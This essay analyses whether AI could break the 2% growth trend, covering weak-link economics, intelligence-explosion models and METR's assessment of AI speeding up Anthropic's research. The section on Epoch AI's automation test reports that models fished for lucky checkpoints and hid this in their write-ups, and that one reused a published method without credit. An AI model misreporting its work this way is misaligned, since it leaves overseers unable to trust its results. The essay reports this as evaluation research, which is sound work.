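Jones suggests that even very capable AI might leave economic growth near its old rate because, when every part of a process is necessary, the worst part limits the whole. Economists call this the theory of weak links, or the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

Suppose a company has 100 workers, and each unit of its product takes one hour of design and one hour of assembly. With 50 people on each task, it makes 50 units an hour. Then AI takes over all the design work, instantly and at no cost. If the 50 designers leave, the company still makes 50 units an hour, because assembly is no faster. If they retrain as assemblers, it makes 100 units an hour, and better AI designers can't raise output further.

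Programming is a real case of this kind. Narayanan divides a software engineer's job into deciding what to build, writing and fixing the code, and delivering something the engineer can answer for. He estimates that coding was only about a third of the work before AI. If AI did all the coding without taking any of the engineers' time, and they spent that time on the other two thirds of the job, they would produce at most one and a half times as much. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) looked at reported layoffs in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* and found that every company they examined was under financial pressure. Narayanan suggests that AI was the more convenient explanation.

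Most tasks aren't as rigidly connected as design and assembly in the example. A company with plentiful free designs could choose ones that are easier to assemble. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, extra output from one task can't make up for a shortage in another. At σ = 1 or above, a fixed amount of one task no longer caps total output, so an unlimited supply of another would make output unlimited. In between, if AI does a share s of equally important tasks without limit, a standard formula multiplies output by

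(1 / (1 − s))^k,

where k is σ/(1 − σ) if the displaced workers do nothing and 1/(1 − σ) if they all move to the remaining tasks.

| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0.2, workers idle | σ = 0.2, workers move | σ = 0.5, workers idle | σ = 0.5, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2× | 2.4× | 2× | 4× |
| 75% | 1.4× | 5.7× | 4× | 16× |
| 90% | 1.8× | 18× | 10× | 100× |

In one of Jones's illustrative calculations, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which he takes to be half of the economy's inputs, and total output rises by just 19%. The calculation assumes that the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.2 and that displaced workers do nothing. A 19% gain equals almost nine years of growth at 2% a year. If it arrived over two decades, annual growth would rise from 2% to a little under 3% for that period, then return to 2%. Economists would consider this a large gain, but it would hardly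 be a break with past growth.

The conclusion also depends heavily on the assumptions. In the table, moving the workers, or raising σ from 0.2 to 0.5, changes the result far more than any plausible improvement in the AI would. In their 2023 debate, *The Great Inflection?*, Clancy and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu disagree about these assumptions. Besiroglu argues that output could grow ten- or a hundredfold even if AI could only ever do three quarters of all tasks. By the formula, that requires a σ of about 0.4 to 0.7, with the displaced workers moving to the remaining tasks.

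Matt Clancy, an economist, replies that growth didn't accelerate when machines took over the work of dockers, assembly-line workers and the clerks who once did calculations by hand, even though those workers found other jobs. He explains this with a simple model. Suppose machines take over 1% of the tasks of invention each year, which frees 1% of the workforce for the remaining tasks, but new ideas become harder to find, so each task needs 1% more labour every year. The two effects cancel, and growth continues at a steady 2%. In this model, growth would slow down without automation.

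Falling prices have a similar effect. An ordinary desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, but as computing became cheap, people spent most of their money on other things. Software now accounts for about 2% of the American economy, so making it free would help the economy only modestly. Meanwhile, as the economist William Baumol described, sectors that are hard to automate, such as health care and education, take up a growing share of spending.

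Besiroglu answers that engineers automated past work one small piece at a time, and each piece required changes elsewhere. AI that could do whatever a person can do would take over many tasks at once, and companies could run more copies of it by buying more chips. He also expects bottlenecks to delay rapid growth instead of preventing it. Investors would have the most reason to automate the last remaining tasks, and doing so would release all the gains those tasks had held back. The two agree that explosive growth requires either much faster automation than in the past or the automation of everything.

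### Two readings of the long record

Clancy and Besiroglu define explosive growth as at least ten times the rate of the past century, lasting for a decade or more. At 20% a year, the economy would grow sixfold in ten years; the same growth takes about ninety years at 2%. Besiroglu gave explosive growth a 65% chance, and Clancy 10% to 20%, assuming AI could do most or all human tasks.

Besiroglu's higher figure partly reflects a longer view of history. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson divides the past into growth modes, each with its own steady rate. He roughly estimates that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. The two transitions sped up growth by factors of about 280 and 60. Another speedup of that size would leave the economy doubling every few weeks or months.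 The argument rests on two cases, but people in the farming era also had no precedent for growth as fast as industry's.

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fits a single accelerating curve, with random shocks, to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. The fitted model usually reaches infinity at a finite date, as a hyperbola does, with a median of 2047. Output can't be infinite, so this isn't a literal forecast, but it does mean that steady growth, which seems normal today, is not what the whole record would lead us to expect.

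Besiroglu associates a well-known explanation for the acceleration with the economist Michael Kremer. Unlike a building or a machine, an idea can be used by any number of people without wearing out. If everyone has a similar chance of producing a useful idea, the percentage growth rate of technology is proportional to population. If population also grows until technology can only just feed it, population is proportional to the level of technology. The percentage growth rate of technology is then proportional to the level of technology, which is the condition for hyperbolic growth.

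Three objections to this reading are common. The first is that the early data are very poor. Nobody recorded the world's output in 5000 BC, and most early figures are a guess about population multiplied by an assumed income close to subsistence. They can't show whether growth rose smoothly or in a few steps, so they aren't enough to decide between Roodman's curve and Hanson's modes. They do show that growth has been far faster in recent centuries than in ancient times, because extending modern rates backwards would soon shrink the world economy to almost nothing.

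A second objection is that the acceleration stopped. World output grew by about 5% a year in the 1960s and has grown by about 3% a year more recently, well below what a curve like Roodman's would suggest. According to the explanation based on ideas, growth slowed because higher incomes stopped leading to faster population growth. People who became richer began to have fewer children, and world population growth fell from about 2% a year in the 1960s to less than 1%. Besiroglu adds that human biology would in any case have limited population growth to a few per cent a year.

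That answer leads to the third objection, that population growth drove the long trend. Besiroglu accepts this and uses it to support his case. If AI can do the work of researchers, companies can add "digital workers" as fast as they can build chips, and more output would again produce more minds. Electricity and computers didn't restore this link between output and minds because neither could fully replace a human worker.

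This defence succeeds, but it changes what the long record is evidence for. A trend that depended on population, and stopped when population growth slowed, is not by itself a reason to expect another acceleration. It supports the conditional prediction that growth would speed up if something could replace human labour in producing ideas. Ten thousand years of economic estimates have no bearing on whether AI can do that. The 2% trend has the same weakness, because it comes from an economy in which people remained necessary for most tasks and can't show what would happen if they no longer were.

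Clancy and Besiroglu also discuss the fastest growth on record, in China, South Korea and other Asian economies, several of which grew by more than 10% a year for long periods. These cases show that a society can reorganize itself very quickly. But these countries were catching up by adopting technology that others had already invented, and economies at the technological frontier can't grow that way.

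### Adoption and productivity so far

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers. The Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu is near the bottom of that range, projecting a 0.71% gain in American productivity over ten years. The economist Anton Korinek is near the top, with output growing by 18% a year in his fastest scenario. AI Frontiers calls the gap between them 25-fold, but that compares a ten-year total with an annual rate. Acemoglu's figure is about 0.07% a year, while growth of 18% a year would make the economy about five times as large in a decade.

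Acemoglu's figure is low because he thinks AI will mainly help with easy tasks, which have a clear measure of success and a simple connection between action and result. Teaching a class and diagnosing a cough have neither. He argues that without a clear measure of success, AI can only imitate people and won't surpass them. His distinction is close to the one in the capability data, where progress has been fastest on tasks that a computer can grade. Korinek instead sees difficulty as a continuous scale and expects AI to keep advancing to harder tasks.

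The evidence up to May 2026 was closer to the low forecasts. AI Frontiers cites US Census data showing that fewer than 10% of businesses in most sectors had adopted AI. Wages in occupations exposed to AI had not changed noticeably relative to wages in other occupations, and the number of patents per American researcher had not risen. Narayanan and Kapoor quote with approval Thompson's summary that economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed vulnerable. Narayanan notes that the number of radiologists has grown, although the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted about a decade ago that they would be practically extinct within five years. He adds that employment of translators has stayed fairly stable, even though machine translation came close to human quality nearly ten years ago.

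Limited use helps explain why AI has had so little visible effect on economic totals. In 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours, according to slides Narayanan based on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. If AI made those hours a quarter more productive, output per hour across the economy would rise by 0.1% to 0.9%, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. The usage figures predate agents that can work for hours without help, so they are a poor guide to 2027.

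Growth in total output could also overstate AI's effect on productivity. Data centres count as output when companies build them, whether or not anyone becomes more productive by using them. At the current level of spending on AI, a construction boom could raise growth for several years and then end. Output per hour worked would be better evidence, if measured over a long period and in sectors that use AI but don't produce it.

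The data fit the view of AI as a normal technology, but they don't count for much against the AI 2027 forecasters, because those forecasters also expected gradual adoption until strong AGI arrives. The data do count against the view that the models of 2023 to 2025 would by themselves transform the economy within a few years.

Some critics think these statistics miss what matters. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that the economic effects may be gradual, but asks whether AI might do more than any earlier technology to change what it means to be human. That would be a change in kind, and it could happen even if growth stayed at 2%.

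### Whether evidence can settle the dispute

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that the debate is less about AI than about how technology and history work. Fisher and Severini distinguish "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, from "skeptics". In their view, the two camps disagree about whether intelligence without biology is possible, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether innovation will outrun the obstacles it creates. If obstacles grow faster than innovations, progress stagnates; if they grow at the same rate, growth is steady; and if innovations grow faster, growth accelerates without an obvious limit. Fisher and Severini doubt that science can prove any of the answers, and conclude that historians and philosophers should contribute more to the debate.

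Forecasters have sometimes mistaken a curve for a law. In the early 1900s, the American historian Henry Adams extended the growth of coal production into a general "law of acceleration" and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. A century later, the forecaster Theodore Modis, who criticized Kurzweil for mistaking S-curves for exponentials, fitted an S-curve to internet use in the United States and expected it to level off at about 72% of the population, but it has since passed 90%.

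Narayanan and Kapoor describe their disagreements with critics in a similar way. They call the two positions worldviews, each with its own assumptions and vocabulary, and say the points their critics mainly dispute are often not the ones they themselves consider important. They also expect that if they are wrong, they will be entirely wrong, because the parts of their position support one another.

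Fisher and Severini are right that data can't decide whether 150 years or ten thousand is the proper baseline, but they go too far in treating the main disagreements as beyond the reach of evidence. Much of the disagreement between Clancy and Besiroglu is about what share of tasks AI can do, how easily one task can substitute for another, and how fast displaced workers move, all of which economists can estimate at least roughly. AI Frontiers suggests watching whether research output begins to grow with computing power instead of the number of researchers. If it did, AI would be supplying what population growth supplied for most of history, and the 2% trend would no longer be a reliable guide to future growth.

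## Self-improvement: the mechanism that could turn a trend into a break

Companies that build AI already use it to help build the next version. If each improved version in turn gives more help with the next, a steady trend could turn into hyperbolic growth, at least for a while. Otherwise, AI speeds up research only the way better computers and software always have.

### Good's argument

I. J. Good made the case for an explosion in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity, and reasoned as follows.

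1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
3. Those machines could design still better ones, and so on.

Therefore, an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

Given Good's definition, the first two steps are hard to dispute. The third doesn't specify how large the improvements are, and even an endless series of them can add up to little. In Naam's example, where the gains shrink, they add up to a single doubling.

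The feedback can also begin while AI does only part of the research, much earlier than in Good's account, which starts with a machine that beats people at everything. METR (2026) made this point in May when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up AI research before fully automating it.

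### When the loop sustains itself

Economists have a standard model of how research produces ideas, which Charles Jones published in 1995. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies it to AI. If A is the level of AI software and R is the research effort that goes into improving it, then

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ / A^β,

where δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. With λ = 0.6, twice the effort makes progress 52% faster instead of 100% faster, because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.3, each doubling of A slows progress by 19% if effort stays the same.

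When people do the research, a company can keep progress steady by hiring more researchers every year. Suppose instead that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling A doubles the amount of research those chips can do. R is then proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. The table assumes λ = 0.6 and a first doubling that takes a year.

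| Doubling | β = 0.3 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9.7 months | 12 months | 14.8 months |
| Third | 7.9 months | 12 months | 18.2 months |
| Fourth | 6.4 months | 12 months | 22.4 months |
| Fifth | 5.2 months | 12 months | 27.6 months |
| Time for ten doublings | 4.7 years | 10 years | 30 years |

With β = 0.3, A would double infinitely many times within 5.3 years. Something would stop the growth before then, but A would already be a thousand times higher after 4.7 years. With β = 0.9, AI researchers keep making progress forever, but each step takes longer than the last. Good's argument describes both cases equally well, so it can't establish that an explosion would happen.

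### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He challenges the assumption that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was several orders of magnitude above ours. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, increases a thousandfold in under 18 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks that claims this extraordinary need equally strong evidence, and that Bostrom and other leading defenders of the hypothesis haven't supplied it.

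Thorstad warns in particular against extrapolating from a period of fast growth. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population, and the curve implied that the population would become infinite by 2026. It is now 2026, and the population is a little over eight billion. The United Nations projection that Thorstad cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad's main empirical objection is that ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody replaces the fish, so the easy catches go first and the rest take longer. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Rich countries increased spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell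 by 15%. He also cites the 18-fold rise in the research effort behind Moore's law between 1971 and 2014.

These examples show that β is greater than zero, but an explosion requires only that β be smaller than λ. Moore's law is a poor example for Thorstad. Research effort grew 18-fold over 43 years, which is just over four doublings, while chips went through more than twenty doublings, or about five for every doubling of effort. In the model, steady growth of this kind means that λ is about five times β, so progress in chips would have exploded if chips had done the research themselves, in proportion to their power.

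It didn't, because engineers still had to do much of the work. Naam used Intel's steady progress as evidence against runaway growth, but Intel also relied on engineers for much of its work. He has since restated the sceptical view in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026).

Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If a research project needs both thought and experiments, thinking a hundred times faster does little to shorten the wait for experiments. This is the weak-link problem applied to research, and AI research relies on experiments that use a great deal of computing power. Defenders of the intelligence explosion hypothesis can reply that researchers with more time to think will choose better experiments, but how much this saves is an empirical question.

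Thorstad's demand for evidence was reasonable in 2024, when defenders relied mostly on abstract arguments. But the claim he disputes is ambitious, and he separates it from weaker economic claims about AI, which he considers contentious but worth taking seriously. Making five years of ordinary progress in one would matter a great deal to governments and AI companies, even if growth then slowed and machines never surpassed people by as much as people surpass mice.

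### Two conditions for an explosion

The standard model uses a single measure of research effort, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organization GovAI, finds this implausible and uses two measures instead: *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency*, the amount of research it does per unit of computing on those tasks.

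A software intelligence explosion is one in which the stock of chips and the number of human researchers stay fixed. It requires AI to improve quickly in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks almost instantly, but progress is still limited by the tasks people have to do. If only capability improves, AI can do more and more tasks, but the same chips have to be divided among them.

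The capability condition depends on how easily one task can substitute for another. Even with unlimited computing, the tasks left to people limit total research, just as they limit output in a partly automated economy. With Tadepalli's elasticity of substitution of 0.61, research could rise at most sixfold if AI did half the tasks, and about 370-fold if it did 90%. Each time AI takes over half of the remaining tasks, the limit rises another sixfold.

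Each condition depends on a rate of return, which is the number of times a quantity doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. For efficiency, the quantity is the amount of research AI can do on its chips, and for capability it is the ceiling described above. An explosion happens if both returns are greater than one. Tadepalli calculated the efficiency return from published estimates of algorithmic progress, and the capability return from the growth of METR's time horizons and the distribution of the times people need for research tasks.

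| | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Tadepalli then ran the model many times, drawing each input's value from its range of uncertainty. An explosion occurred in 49% of the runs. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of them, and published estimates also disagree most about its rate of progress. None of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

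The 49% counts any return above one as an explosion, however slow. At the central estimate of 1.07, the formula implies that each doubling of efficiency would eventually take at most about 4% less time than the one before. If the first took eight months, the next would take about 7.6 months, and the process would take at least fifteen years to run away. Even a capability return far above one wouldn't change this, because the lower return determines the pace.

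The model also leaves out the computing that AI researchers need for training and experiments, as Tadepalli points out. It counts only the computing that runs them, so it can't be used to answer Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks. A shortage of chips for experiments could prevent an explosion in many of the runs that produced one. But real companies keep buying chips, so AI progress could speed up for several years even if the conditions for a purely software-driven explosion never hold.

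### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence about the loop comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team's work was equivalent to that of two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR does not accept payment for such work, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), but Anthropic provided free use of its models.

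METR compared the growth of Anthropic's internal capability index since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny gives these results:

| Comparison | Later rate relative to earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers | 1.4× |

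METR offered two explanations for why the figure for all developers was lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make part of its apparent speed-up an artifact, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

A faster trend doesn't by itself show that AI caused the acceleration. Epoch AI attributed the earlier acceleration, in 2024, to the arrival of reasoning models, which human researchers developed. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, but stressed how uncertain this was. Progress was at 1.9 times the old rate, so by this estimate it would have been at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

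Outsiders can't check this attribution, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. According to METR, Anthropic wanted to protect information that could speed up other AI developers. METR's access makes its judgement worth more than an outsider's guess, but readers have to take the 80% figure largely on trust. The benchmark result is stronger evidence, though it covers only well-specified tasks, and success on those can overstate an AI's usefulness. A study listed in METR's *Notes* found in March that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a standard benchmark's tests.

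METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, but researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that is met if the rate of progress doubles and AI is plausibly the cause. In its filing for a stock market listing, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra thinks it already has. In the companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

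### How much faster researchers work

Cotra, who works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment, argues that AI must be speeding up researchers far more than it speeds up progress. Capability depends on both training compute and methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double in speed. For example, if compute grows 5× a year and methods had been improving 3× a year, methods would have to improve about 3.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three, partly because AI may not be responsible for the whole speed-up.

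Methods, in turn, depend on both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing for experiments stays fixed, the rate at which methods improve grows with the square root of researchers' work. Doubling that rate then takes four times as much work, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that the work would have to increase perhaps tenfold, as if every researcher had ten days for each calendar day.

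Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelvefold, which Cotra considers surprisingly close. That agreement is weak support, since METR's review in May had criticized Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey and noted that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. Other estimates are lower. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from the same figure that coding agents alone must have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, assuming the code was as good as before, but others at METR disagree. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered even a fourfold boost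 very unlikely for the models Anthropic had that spring.

A large boost also favours an explosion less than it first appears to. If ten times as much work makes methods improve only 2.5 times as fast, then λ is about 0.4, and the loop can sustain itself only if β is even lower. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but we can't tell from one year of faster progress whether it does compound.

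### Can AI do the research by itself?

A month before METR's assessment, Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a test of whether models could make a discovery in AI research without human help. The researchers chose a recent training method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They asked two models that had never seen the paper on it, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a method that would also beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time for experiments and no internet access.

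Neither model succeeded. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when the researchers compared results after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, and Sol seemed to have achieved that by copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from lucky results. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol did not mention them in its write-up at all.

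Newer models that had probably been trained on the paper did better, but still fell short of its results. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. These models already had the idea, so their difficulty was making it work.

This is only one task, and a demanding one. The researchers chose a method that was already known to work, and most human teams given the same budget and no hint would probably not have discovered it either. The misleading write-ups may matter more for the feedback loop than the low scores, because people have to check AI's results before building on them, which takes time that AI was supposed to save.

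The test is compatible with METR's findings. A model that can't run a research project may still write most of the code, launch experiments and analyse the results for a person who decides what to try. In Tadepalli's terms, AI could already do a large share of the tasks while the tasks left to people limit overall progress. Progress could then double even if AI is not close to replacing researchers. Whether it doubles again depends on how quickly the remaining human share shrinks.

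### What would show a self-sustaining loop

Forecasts moved sharply after METR's report, though not uniformly. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Earlier, even the project's most aggressive forecaster had given only even odds of its arriving before 2029. The main evidence for the new forecast was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research, which is the kind of evidence that METR's redactions make hard to check. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

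The next two years should help to separate these views, because a one-off gain and a self-sustaining loop produce different patterns of progress. Suppose AI has given researchers a fixed boost that doubled the rate of software progress, and that staff numbers continue to grow as before. The faster progress uses up ideas more quickly than staff growth can offset, so the rate drifts back towards its old level. If AI does all the research and improves with each round, the rate can keep rising. The table again uses λ = 0.6, with efficiency doubling every eight months before AI began to help.

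| | Rate now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off gain, β = 0.9 | 2× the old rate | 1.2× | 1.1× |
| One-off gain, β = 0.3 | 2× | 1.6× | 1.4× |
| Self-sustaining loop, β = 0.3 | 2× | 5.3× | The formula has already reached infinity |

The last row is an extreme case because it assumes that no tasks are left to humans and that there is no shortage of chips for experiments. A rate that stayed at twice its old level would fall between the patterns. It would mean that AI's help was growing fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, but not fast enough to speed progress up further.

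The best evidence for a self-improvement loop would be several successive doublings of efficiency, each faster than the last, while computing and staff grew no faster than before. The evidence would be even stronger if the acceleration continued after spending on chips levelled off. A single impressive model would not settle the matter, as Claude Mythos Preview showed, and neither would a rise in AI-written code. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion will occur, more than all the other inputs together. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of that rate, but Anthropic redacted them.

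## Which parts of AI are search and optimization, and what the word "just" adds

The second claim starts from the premise that machine learning is search and optimization. This accurately describes how engineers build AI systems and part of what those systems do when they run. It describes the finished neural network less accurately, and it doesn't support the conclusion people reach by adding the word "just".

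### Search problems and optimization problems

A search problem has a set of states, a starting state, moves between states, and a test that recognizes a goal. In Sokoban, a computer puzzle set in a warehouse, a state is the position of the worker and all the boxes, a move is one step in any of four directions, and the goal test checks whether every box is on a target square. The worker can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. If about three moves are possible at each step, there are 3^50, or roughly 7 × 10^23, sequences of fifty moves.

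An optimization problem has a set of possible inputs x and a function f, and the task is to find the x that makes f(x) as small as possible. There is no goal test, so someone who has found a good answer may be unable to tell whether a better one exists.

Search and optimization problems are easy to convert into each other. A search problem becomes an optimization problem if we minimize a function f that is 0 for goal states and 1 for all others, and we can turn an optimization problem into a search problem by looking for any x with f(x) below a chosen value. Almost any task with a recognizable result fits these definitions, including writing a proof and planning a holiday, so it would be surprising if AI didn't.

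The idea that intelligence involves search is nearly as old as AI. In 1976 the computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon stated it as the hypothesis that people and computers both solve problems by generating possible solutions and modifying them step by step until one passes a test. They called this the heuristic search hypothesis. A heuristic is a rule of thumb for choosing what to try first.

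Newell and Simon did not think that more search meant more intelligence. To solve 5x + 3 = 2x + 15, a program might try x = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the two sides agree. A better program subtracts 2x from both sides, subtracts 3, divides by 3, and gets x = 4 without trying any wrong answers. Sometimes a new way of looking at a problem removes the search altogether. One example is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left when two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard. Trying every arrangement would take far too long. But opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so the dominoes can't cover the board.

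Newell and Simon saw intelligence largely as the ability to use a problem's structure to avoid searching. They noted that chess programs could examine a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom examined more than a hundred. Their hypothesis was also a theory of human thought, so calling AI "search" does not by itself rank it below people.

In 1982 Tom Mitchell extended the idea to learning in an article called "Generalization as Search". The learner searches through general rules for one that agrees with the examples. Suppose the examples are shapes that are red or blue and round or square, and a rule can specify each property or leave it open, which gives nine rules. If a red circle belongs to the category being learned, four rules remain: "red and round", "red", "round" and "anything". If a blue circle does not belong, only "red and round" and "red" remain. Both fit the two examples,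 but they classify a red square differently, so the learner needs something other than the examples to choose between them.

### Training as optimization

Modern machine learning replaces the list of rules with a formula whose weights can take any value. Training looks for the weights w that make the average loss over n examples as small as possible:

L(w) = (loss on example 1 + … + loss on example n) / n.

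Take the toy network that predicts w times its input, and give it two examples. The right answer for the input 1 is 2, and the right answer for the input 2 is 3. With squared error as the loss,

L(w) = ½ × [(w − 2)² + (2w − 3)²],

and the slope of L is 5w − 8. Gradient descent repeatedly replaces w with w − r × slope, where r is a small number called the learning rate. The table shows two steps with r = 0.1.

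| | w | Average loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 6.5 | −8 |
| After one step | 0.8 | 1.7 | −4 |
| After two steps | 1.2 | 0.5 | −2 |

Each step halves the distance to the best value, w = 1.6, where the slope is zero. The loss there is still 0.1, because no value of w fits both examples exactly.

Large networks learn in the same way. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used the chess program Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from ten million human games, which gave them 15.3 billion examples. They then used ten million steps of gradient descent to train a network with 270 million weights to predict Stockfish's estimates, so "optimization" is the correct word for this stage of building an AI system.

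### Search when the system runs

Game programs search in the literal sense. DeepMind's AlphaZero and its open-source successor, Leela Chess Zero, combine a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. The network outputs a policy, which gives a probability to every legal move, and a value, which estimates who will win. The search program repeatedly starts from the current position and follows moves that have a high probability or have led to good positions so far. After a few hundred tries, it plays the move it has tried most often. Training then adjusts the policy to match how often the search tried each move, so that the next search starts from better guesses.

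Ruoss and colleagues held a tournament that shows how much the search adds, in Elo points.

| | Policy only | Value only | 400 rounds of tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Leela with search is 566 points stronger than its policy alone, enough to score about 96% in a match between the two.

Reasoning models do something similar with language. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe the language model as a policy that guides a search over possible chains of thought, much as Leela's policy guides a search over moves. When a verifier can check the answers, developers can sample many attempts and keep those that pass. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

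1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and five hundred give more than 99%. Reinforcement learning on the successful chains then raises the chance of success per attempt. If that reaches 20%, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success.

Calling a reasoning model "search" explains little of its success. By the same formula, if p were one in a billion, a search of five hundred attempts would succeed about once in two million searches. A program that types at random can run the same search as a reasoning model, but the model's trained network gives it a higher p.

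### What the minimization leaves open

Training minimizes error on examples whose answers are already known, and nobody needs a model for those. The aim is generalization, which means performing well on cases that were not in the training data. The minimization does not define it. For the two examples above, the formula x + 1 has zero loss, but so does

x + 1 + c(x − 1)(x − 2)

for every value of c, because the last term vanishes at both inputs. For the input 10, the prediction is 11 if c = 0 and 83 if c = 1. The loss gives no reason to prefer either one.

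The network's structure, the details of training, and the amount and variety of data all influence which solution training finds. When Ruoss and colleagues trained on only 10,000 games, networks with seven million or more weights overfitted: they kept improving on the training positions while getting worse on new ones. With 100,000 games, they no longer overfitted. Training was optimization in both cases, so calling it optimization doesn't explain why these networks generalized only with more data.

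Trained on the full dataset, the largest network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in training, so memorization can explain very little of that success.

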